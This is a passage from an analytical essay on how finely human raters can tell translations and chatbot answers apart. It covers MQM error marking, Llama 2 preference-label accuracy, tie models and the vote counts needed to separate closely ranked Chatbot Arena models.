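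| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Ties | Human share without ties | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 19 | 46% | −0.16 |
| Meaning | Document | 104 | 74 | 22 | 58% | 0.30 |
| English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 36 | 62% | 0.42 |
| English | Document | 99 | 44 | 57 | 69% | 0.71 |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every condition except when raters judged the meaning of single sentences, where chance could easily explain the machine's small lead. The last column applies the forced-choice formula only to votes that were not ties, so it is only a rough guide. Even when raters judged whole documents, the difference was below one JND.

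In one article, about a new app, the human translation used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice this inconsistency, so extra votes on single sentences would not reveal it. When Läubli and colleagues took the majority vote on each item, the preference became clearer in every condition except the one where raters judged the meaning of single sentences.

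A longer text also gives the rater more evidence. If each of eight sentences independently showed the same advantage in fluency, reading them together could multiply d′ by up to √8, or about 2.8. The rise from 0.42 to 0.71 is smaller, so the fluency votes don't show that context mattered. The votes on meaning are better evidence that it did, because adding up slight preferences for the machine would not produce a preference for the human. But only two raters judged meaning on single sentences. One preferred the machine by 59 to 42, and the other split 44 to 44. On documents, four raters judged the same 50 articles, so their votes were not fully independent and the significance test overstates the strength of the result.

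Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the test. Half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In their re-test, five raters ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, with the neighbouring sentences in view. The human translation ranked significantly above Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, while Microsoft's was slightly, but not significantly, ahead on text originally written in English.

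They then reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores. On sentences first written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translations about 5 points out of 100 higher than Microsoft's, and the gap was significant when those sentences were analysed alone. The crowd workers had therefore detected a difference, but it disappeared when the Microsoft team averaged these scores with those for sentences on which the machine did as well as people.

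Expertise probably mattered too. Two of the five raters were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual language-technology researchers. On TrueSkill, a rating system comparable to Elo, the professionals put the human translations 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's and the researchers put them 0.38 ahead. Only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (κ of 0.254 against 0.130, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two professionals are too few to show how much expertise matters in general.

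More votes could have made up for less sensitive raters, but they would not have supplied the missing context or changed the mix of sentences in the test.

### Marking errors by type and severity

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme developed in two European Union projects. The rater highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. These annotations record what the rater noticed, which a vote does not. A major error adds 5 penalty points, most minor errors add 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to annotate adds 25. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, usually a sentence, so lower is better.

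Suppose a Chinese report says a flood displaced at least 40 families. One translation is accurate but contains three clumsy phrases. Another reads smoothly but has "at most 40 families". A rater who gives a single score from 0 to 6 might give both a 4, taking two points off the first for style and two off the second for the wrong number. Under MQM, the clumsy translation gets 3 penalty points and the smooth one gets 5, and the rater's marks show which errors led to each score. A rater who has to look for errors may also be more likely to notice the wrong number.

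Which translation scores better depends on the weight given to major errors. The two would tie if a major error counted for 3 points, and the smooth one would win if it counted for 2. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to separate systems, so their choice is not evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

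They applied the scheme to ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. Three professionals marked every segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | WMT's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM cost |
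|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | (9) | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | (1) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| Tencent | (4) | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5) | 5.19 (5) |
| THUNLP | (8) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| DiDi | (2) | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |

WMT's crowd workers ranked Human B last of nine translations, and their ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. In English to German, WMT's raters ranked a human paraphrase of an existing translation last of ten, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

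The two 0–6 columns use the same rating scale, so their disagreement is mostly due to the raters. Professionals using that simple scale ranked the systems almost exactly as the MQM annotators did, which suggests that most of the improvement over crowd ratings came from hiring professionals.

Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking becomes necessary when two systems are close. Their example is Tencent and DiDi, which are 0.04 apart on the professionals' 0–6 scale and further apart on MQM, the error-marking scale. But the scales have different units. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine, the gap is 29% on the 0–6 scale and 35% on MQM, so error marking increases it only modestly. The two methods agreed much less well on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

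The marks do give developers information that a score lacks, such as that mistranslated words and phrases caused most of the major errors. But they are expensive. The researchers estimated that putting about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as the full data would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

### How many errors are there?

The number of errors marked also depends on each rater's criterion. On the Chinese-to-English texts, the most lenient professional gave an average error score of 3.50 and the strictest gave 6.27, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst of the ten translations. These differences did not distort the ranking because every rater judged all ten translations of the same documents. Groups of raters can differ even more. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced a simpler scheme that records the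 severity of errors but not their categories, reported that WMT's earlier MQM annotators had marked seven times as many errors per segment as a newly hired group.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared highly skilled professional translators with WMT's assessors. The translators marked 90% of the errors that the assessors marked, but the assessors marked only 21% of the errors that the translators marked. The assessors may have missed about four in five errors, but the same figures could arise if the translators flagged every slightly unnatural phrase. Separating sensitivity to errors from the criterion for marking them would require some passages known to be free of errors.

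Even the skilled translators marked only 65% of the errors another group found, and that group marked only 52% of the errors the translators found. If every mark were a real error and the two groups found errors independently, both would have missed about 17% of all errors (0.35 × 0.48). The true share would be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see, and lower if some marks are mistaken. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that rounds of human marking overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks.

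### How large a score difference do people notice?

Developers usually judge small changes to a system with automatic metrics, because human evaluation is slow. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how large a difference in a metric has to be before people notice that one system is better. They used 6,530 pairs of systems that people had already evaluated. For each size of metric difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it, counted how often the metric and the human scores favoured the same system, and then fitted a smooth curve to the results.

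| Metric | 60% agreement | 75% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.79 | never reached |
| ChrF | 0.54 | 1.28 | 3.05 |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and ChrF does the same with sequences of characters. CometKiwi is a neural network that scores a translation against the source text, without a reference.

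The 75% column is close to a published just-noticeable difference for translation systems, but it concerns averages over many sentences. Pooling many judgments lets people reliably confirm a difference between two systems that is almost invisible in any one pair of translations.

The curves also combine the raters' errors with the metric's. BLEU never reaches 90% because it measures quality poorly, however well people can see the difference. It is least reliable for comparing systems from different teams. A lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with human judgment about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Better metrics also have blind spots. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found them in every metric it tested,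 using pairs of translations that differed by one planted error, such as "king" for "duke".

CometKiwi matched human judgment on 84.3% of pairs from 2019 to 2021 and on 74.5% from 2022 and 2023, and agreement also fell for every other metric that Kocmi and colleagues tested. One of their explanations is that newer systems are closer in quality and therefore harder for people to rank. But the texts and the method of human evaluation also changed between the two periods, and almost none of the systems were large language models.

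### A reported perceptibility threshold

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tested whether people could perceive differences within single pairs of translations. They trained a translation model by reinforcement learning, using two automatic quality scores as the reward. One bilingual rater per language then compared the original and trained models' translations of 50 sentences, without knowing which model produced which.

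| Language | Gain in ChrF++ | Preferred trained model | Preferred original | Tie | Votes without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% | 38 |
| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% | 23 |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 42 |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% | 35 |

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe this as "a clear perceptibility threshold" and suggest that people typically can't perceive gains below about 2 points of ChrF++, a variant of ChrF that also counts words. The data cannot support a threshold that precise. By Lee's rule, 42 votes are just enough to detect a difference of one JND, so the Turkish comparison would often miss anything smaller. The 23 Bengali votes were only enough to reliably detect a preference of about 84% or more. The researchers also call the evaluation underpowered for small gains.

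Each language also had a different rater, and the Bengali rater called a tie three times as often as the Turkish one, perhaps because of a stricter criterion. The Chinese gain may have been unusually easy to see because the original model was known to mix Traditional and Simplified characters. For a gain of 1.98 on plain ChrF, the curve from Kocmi and colleagues predicts that human evaluations would favour the higher-scoring system more than 80% of the time. So a gain can be real on average even if one reader of 50 sentences shows no preference for it.

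The training runs show what happens when the source of the reward stops distinguishing between candidates. The model produced 12 translations of each sentence, and the algorithm adjusted it according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + 0.0001)

where rᵢ is the reward for translation i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 12. When the 12 rewards are nearly equal, the denominator is tiny, so trivial differences between them turn into large changes to the model. In a long run on Tibetan, this drove the ChrF++ score below 2, although the untrained model had scored 23. The best version from earlier in the same run had improved on the untrained model by about 2.5 points. Stopping early kept the gain. Here the judges were automatic metrics, but a reward model that gave near-identical scores to strong answers would cause the same problem under this algorithm unless developers guarded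 against it.

### WMT's 2026 evaluation

WMT has since adopted side-by-side comparison. WMT (2026) told participants that people would judge every system "in a contrastive manner" and that weaker systems would gradually receive fewer judgments. This leaves more judgments for comparing strong systems, whose small differences take the most judgments to detect.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes such a protocol. Each screen shows several translations of the same document. The rater marks minor and major errors in each translation, then scores it from 0% to 100% in steps of 5. Written descriptions explain what the scores mean. A score of 85% or more, for example, means that the translation conveys the full meaning, reads naturally and needs little or no proofreading.

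According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's released data contain 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors. Raters graded 49% of these errors as major, so they still found many serious errors in professional-looking output from 2026. The errors are not categorized, which makes it hard to tell which kinds separate the best systems. Only 19% of segment-system pairs received more than one round of annotation, so the rest have no second set of marks to show what the first rater missed.

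Some developers now prefer error marks made by AI. For *North Small Translate* (2026), researchers trained an error detector on human marks alone and found it only marginally better than the baseline, perhaps because the marks were inconsistent. They switched to marks made by a strong AI judge. A detector trained this way will tend to miss whatever the judge misses, which can be a great deal. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two older automatic detectors, one of them based on GPT-4o, found between 33% and 44% of the errors that the skilled translators had marked, which was still more than WMT's human assessors had found.

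## Llama 2: how preference labels weaken as answers become alike

Raters can check a translation against its source, but most chatbot answers have no such reference, and developers rarely publish how sure their raters were. Meta did so for Llama 2, a family of language models that is now long out of date. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) grouped raters' choices by how much better the raters judged the chosen answer to be, then measured how often a reward model predicted the choices in each group. Its predictions were close to perfect for the safety pairs with the clearest differences, and little better than chance for the closest pairs, whether or not they concerned safety.

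### A million graded choices

Each rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. To make the pairs diverse, Meta used different variants of the model and varied the randomness of their answers. The rater then graded the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

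Meta gave raters separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, since a recipe for a bomb can be helpful and unsafe. In the safety comparisons, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and the rater chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in the other 18%. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also find safer answers better.

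Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test them. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the rater had chosen.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
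| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

The overall safety figure is low because close pairs were common. For the average to be 64.5%, at least 56% of the safety pairs must have been in the two weakest grades.

Meta grouped the pairs by how different the rater judged the answers to be, and these percentages show how often a reward model predicted the rater's choice. A psychometric function, which the figures resemble, would group the pairs by their true difference and show how often the rater chose correctly. A rater who overlooks a wrong dose in a medical answer may label the pair "negligibly better", which hides the real difference. A rater impressed by a fluent falsehood may label it "significantly better", and a reward model that has learned the same preference is then counted as correct.

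The reward model's 55% accuracy on the most similar pairs is also ambiguous. Raters may have chosen almost at random on those pairs, in which case no reward model could have done much better, or they may have chosen for consistent reasons that the model failed to learn. Touvron and colleagues mention that raters also agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, so at least some of the decline in accuracy comes from the raters.

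For safety, much of the curve depends on whether the pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer. The safety model matched raters on 94.3% of those pairs, 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. Weighting these rates by how common each kind of pair was gives 64.7%, very close to the overall result. Discarding the pairs in which raters preferred the unsafe answer must also have raised the 94.3%, because a model that could recognise unsafe text would then agree with raters on every remaining mixed pair. So the model had learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones as raters did, but was poor at predicting which of two safe or two unsafe answers they would prefer.

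### More near-ties as the model improved

Touvron and colleagues plotted the four grades batch by batch. The share of pairs with similar answers rose "dramatically over time", and the share graded "significantly better" fell. They attribute both changes to better versions of the model, which more often gave raters two equally good answers to choose between.

This directly supports the third step of the ceiling argument, that most pairs become hard to tell apart as models improve. But other things changed along with the model. Meta told raters to begin with simple prompts and move to harder ones. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (word fragments) to 259, and new raters kept joining. Longer answers to harder questions take more effort to compare, which could make raters choose "unsure" more often even if the answers differed as much as before.

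Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result earlier at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they tested their reward model only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three possible reasons: telling good answers apart may take more ability, the training data contained few good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. They expected returns from further RLHF to diminish once a model's answers scored highly enough.

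### From agreement to accuracy

Other developers reported how often two people chose the same answer. With two simplifying assumptions, such a rate can be turned into an estimate of how often each person is right. Suppose every pair is equally hard and everyone applies the same standard, so that each person picks the better answer with probability p and errs independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

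agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

An agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a p of 75%, or one just-noticeable difference. The table applies the formula to three datasets. The summaries come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), and the answers to instructions come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

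| Material | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% | 87% | 1.6 |
| Instructions | Raters who made the training data | 72.6% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Instructions | Raters who did not | 77.3% | 87% | 1.6 |
| Dialogue | Crowd workers with researchers | 63% | 75% | 1.0 |

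The dialogue figure is the least certain because it comes from only about 320 pairs. From sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 58% to 68%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70% to 80%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But their dataset left out every comparison that a rater had given the weakest grade, which probably raised agreement. Stiennon and colleagues also excluded pairs on which either person was indifferent. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) warn that percentages like these are not directly comparable across studies.

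### Pairs are not equally hard

Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. The formula converts these rates to accuracies of 77% and 89%.

The conversion from agreement to accuracy is unreliable when the data mix easy and hard pairs. Suppose 26% of the dialogue pairs were obvious to everybody and raters could only guess on the other 74%. Agreement would still be 63%, but the raters' average accuracy would be only 63%. As long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, 63% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 63% to 75%, and the formula gives the top of that range.

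Voting can help distinguish these possibilities, because it improves accuracy on moderately hard pairs but not on pairs where raters are guessing. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair had been either obvious or a pure guess, agreement would not have risen. If all pairs had been equally hard and raters had erred independently, it would have risen to 78%. The raters therefore seem to have perceived some difference between the summaries in many of the pairs they disagreed on.

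The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Perhaps one had noticed a flaw the other had missed, and the difference became clear once it was pointed out. They may also have just persuaded each other.

### Raters do not share one standard

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged every pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each. Differences in preferred length were a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in an answer were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. In one example, raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to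 a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, even though they could easily see the difference between the two.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Their method somewhat favours that conclusion, because they left out pairs on which every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference, where raters are most likely to be unable to tell the answers apart. Their result is good evidence about strong disagreements but weaker evidence about near-ties.

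The formula underestimates how well raters discriminate when their tastes differ, because it treats a difference of opinion as a mistake by one of them. It overestimates this ability when raters make the same mistake, because they still agree with each other. For example, Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowd workers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

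Broukhim and colleagues used a different measure, the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers and how much from the raters. Their participants rated written chatbot answers from 1 to 100. A single rating had a reliability of 0.24, and the average of about nine ratings had a reliability of 0.74, just below the level the researchers call good. Most preference datasets have far fewer raters for each pair, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label. The intraclass correlation can show that ratings are consistent but not that they are accurate, because it counts a bias shared by all raters as a property of the answer.

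### Margins, edits and discarded pairs

Meta used the grades to adjust the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the strength of a preference. It subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

In the stronger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher. Without a margin, this gap means a probability of about 95% that the chosen answer is preferred, so training hardly changes the scores. With a margin of 3, training pushes the two scores apart about ten times as hard. The reward model thus learns large score gaps for clear pairs and need not learn them for close ones.

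The large margin raised overall accuracy on helpfulness pairs only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% in the clearest group and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% in the closest. The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues cautioned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. A score gap trained this way no longer corresponds directly to the share of raters who prefer an answer, so a gap of 1.10 points would no longer equal one just-noticeable difference.

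Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the data grew. The company instead trained only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", discarding the two weakest grades. It also had raters improve some of the chosen answers by rewriting them or telling the model what to fix. This gave three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where the model lagged.

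Editing is a sensible response to near-ties because it creates a difference when sampled answers have become too alike. But editors can only add differences they think of, and an editor who missed a false claim would leave it in. Discarding close pairs has a similar weakness, because it removes pairs whose differences raters failed to see along with pairs that really are close.

Researchers disagree about whether to discard close pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that leaving them out made the model worse. They had far less data than Meta, which had enough to discard some labels.

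The training method matters too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The researchers split a dataset into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each. The closest pairs gave the worst results. One likely reason is that when two answers are nearly identical, DPO can make both less probable, including the preferred one. The researchers got better results by using DPO on clear pairs and then training the model to imitate the chosen answer from each close pair.

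They take this as evidence that close pairs still contain useful information. The answers clearly contain some, but the choice between them may add none, because imitating a good answer can help a model even if that answer was no better than the alternative. A fair test would compare imitating the chosen answers with imitating the rejected ones. AI models also supplied the ratings and the final evaluation, so the experiment provides little evidence about what human raters can perceive.

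### Letting raters call a tie

Another approach is to let raters say that two answers are equally good. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, adapted a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 becomes

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + θ e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and θ, which is at least 1, measures how readily raters call ties. Swapping the answers gives the probability that answer 2 wins, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is Bradley and Terry's.

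Liu and colleagues prove that forcing a choice makes reward differences look smaller than they are, if people choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. With a true reward gap of 1 and a θ of 3, the better answer wins about 48% of the time, loses about 11% and ties about 42%. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better answer about 68% of the forced choices, and an ordinary reward model fitted to those choices gives a gap of 0.77.

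The assumption that raters choose at random is doubtful, because even a difference far below the threshold tilts forced choices slightly toward the better answer. Llama 2's data loosely fit this. Its reward models matched 55% of the choices that raters had labelled "negligibly better / unsure", so those choices cannot all have been random. Forcing a choice can therefore preserve a weak signal that would be lost if raters could declare a tie. Ties also depend on how similar each rater thinks two answers must be to count as tied, which is also a problem in public votes on chatbots. Liu and colleagues could test their method only on ties labelled by AI models, because human datasets with ties were scarce.

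### Inferring the strength of a preference

If raters cannot reliably grade how strong their preferences are, other clues, such as how quickly they choose, may show it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such a clue to rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher, with larger gaps for stronger preferences. When the clue is speed, the method ranks each rater's choices separately, so that a slow reader does not appear to have weak preferences. If a ranked group contains only one comparison, there is nothing to rank and the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

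Kaufmann and colleagues tried three clues to preference strength on MultiPref and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose scores correlate with how useful a reward model is in training. Using agreement among the four raters of each pair raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry baseline. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and using response time did not help.

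The failure of response time counts against Xing's proposal that annotation platforms should record it, but perhaps not decisively. MultiPref's raters also had to grade several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

The agreement-based method matched the baseline with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement takes several raters per pair, so the method may not reduce the total amount of labeling compared with a dataset that has one label per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues also discarded ties, the pairs on which preferences are weakest. Agreement is also a poor measure of the size of a difference that every rater misses.

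### Scoring answers of similar quality

Even drawing answers from different models may no longer produce distinct pairs. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river or, less often, a weaver.

They then tested how well automatic scores match human judgments when several answers are about equally good. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 human judgments of each of 10 pairs of answers. They compared the averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores correlated less well with human ratings on answers of similar quality than on the full set, and even less well where raters disagreed strongly.

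Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a correlation falls whenever the items become more alike, even if the scores are as accurate as before. If answers vary in quality by one unit and a model's scoring errors also vary by one unit, scores and quality correlate at 0.71. Among answers that vary by only half a unit, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. To show that models are worse than people on close answers, one would need to check how well half of the 25 raters predict the other half on the same items.

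*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found no such drop for near-identical answers. Three people estimated how ten others would vote on each of 150 pairs of answers. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.63 when the two answers were paraphrases and 0.64 when they were not, although only 26 pairs were paraphrases. The correlation differed more between prompts with one right answer (0.80) and prompts with several (0.57).

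How a reward model scores tied answers matters more for training than the size of any correlation. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favoured one answer in MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie. Skywork, a leading reward model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. This measure cannot fall below 50%, because it always uses the higher-scored answer, and random variation in the scores alone would raise it somewhat. Still, 76% corresponds to a gap of about one just-noticeable difference between answers that most raters had judged equal.

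In training Llama 3, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, used a reward model to select the best one, and trained the language model on it. If the answers are all equally good, the reward model's quirks determine which one is selected, and the language model learns to reproduce those quirks.

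## Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE: public votes on closely matched models

Public leaderboards collect more votes than all but a few developers do, and their top models are now very close. They therefore show how well a large number of votes can, by itself, distinguish models that differ only slightly. Arena began in April 2023 as a free research website, and by 22 November 2026 it had 9.24 million votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026).

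### From blind votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not affect the ratings.

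Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and converts the scores to chess-style ratings. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of votes for the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A 75% share, or odds of 3 to 1, corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so Arena fixed the scale by giving one old model a rating of 1,114. The site counts a tie as half a win for each model (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

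Arena also adjusts for surface features such as length and formatting, a method it calls style control. It estimates how many votes each feature attracts and excludes that advantage from the model's rating. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a similar correction for position in May 2026. The company had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, with no option to call a tie, and found that users favoured the answer on the left. These corrections cannot remove biases that nobody has measured.

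Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of early votes by having graduate students judge 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up the facts. Voters agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

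Those oversights also made the models look closer than they were. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 89% and 87%. On Arena's scale, the voters' preference corresponds to a gap of about 250 points, and the students' to gaps of about 370 and 330. A rating gap therefore depends on how carefully people read as well as on the models.

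### The leading models in November 2026

The table shows the expected vote shares for some gaps on the November leaderboard. The last column gives the number of direct votes needed to detect each difference under Lee's rule.

| Leader (Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527) against | Gap in points | Leader's expected share | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd place (Gemini 4 Argon) | 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| 5th place (Claude Opus 5.5) | 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
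| 10th place (Claude Opus 4.7) | 26 | 53.7% | 1,900 |
| 15th place (Muse Spark 1.2) | 34 | 54.9% | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a very cheap model | 91 | 63% | 160 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 222 | 78% | 33 |

A gap of 191 points is therefore far larger than the gaps between top models. In Arena's ratings from earlier in 2026, the leader was 189 points ahead of gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The top models can be even closer on particular subjects. For software prompts, Arena (2026) rated the top two one point apart, a difference that would take about 1.3 million direct votes to detect.

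In practice, Arena also compares two models using their results against other opponents, and it publishes a margin of error for each rating. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists August margins of 6 points either way for the leading model, which had 17,799 votes, and 4 points for the runner-up, which had 67,203. If margins shrank with the square root of the number of votes, the runner-up's would have been about 3. It may be larger because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too. In November, IT之家 described the leader's 7-point advantage as within the margin of error.

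Arena reports the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, to avoid suggesting more precision than this. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap.

### Close models, distinct answers

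None of these gaps measures how different two answers look to a reader. If the leader wins 51% of its votes against the runner-up, every pair of answers might differ very slightly, with a d′ of about 0.04. Voters might instead see no difference on 98% of prompts and clearly prefer the leader's answer on the other 2%. Or every pair might have an obvious winner, the leader on 51% of prompts and the runner-up on 49%. These three cases give the same rating gap, but the typical pair of answers is below the discrimination threshold in the first two and far above it in the third.

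Real models differ more on some prompts than on others. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations, so an average across topics would not show how far apart the models are on either one.

To tell the cases apart, several people would have to vote on the same two answers, which almost never happens on Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair. The votes are useful for ranking models, but researchers can learn little from them about how small a difference between two answers voters can detect.

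### How many votes a comparison needs

Lee's rule, n = 2.63/margin², follows from the standard error of a win rate, which is about 0.5/√n for n votes. For a 90% chance of a result significant at the 5% level, the true margin must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Setting the margin equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives the rule.

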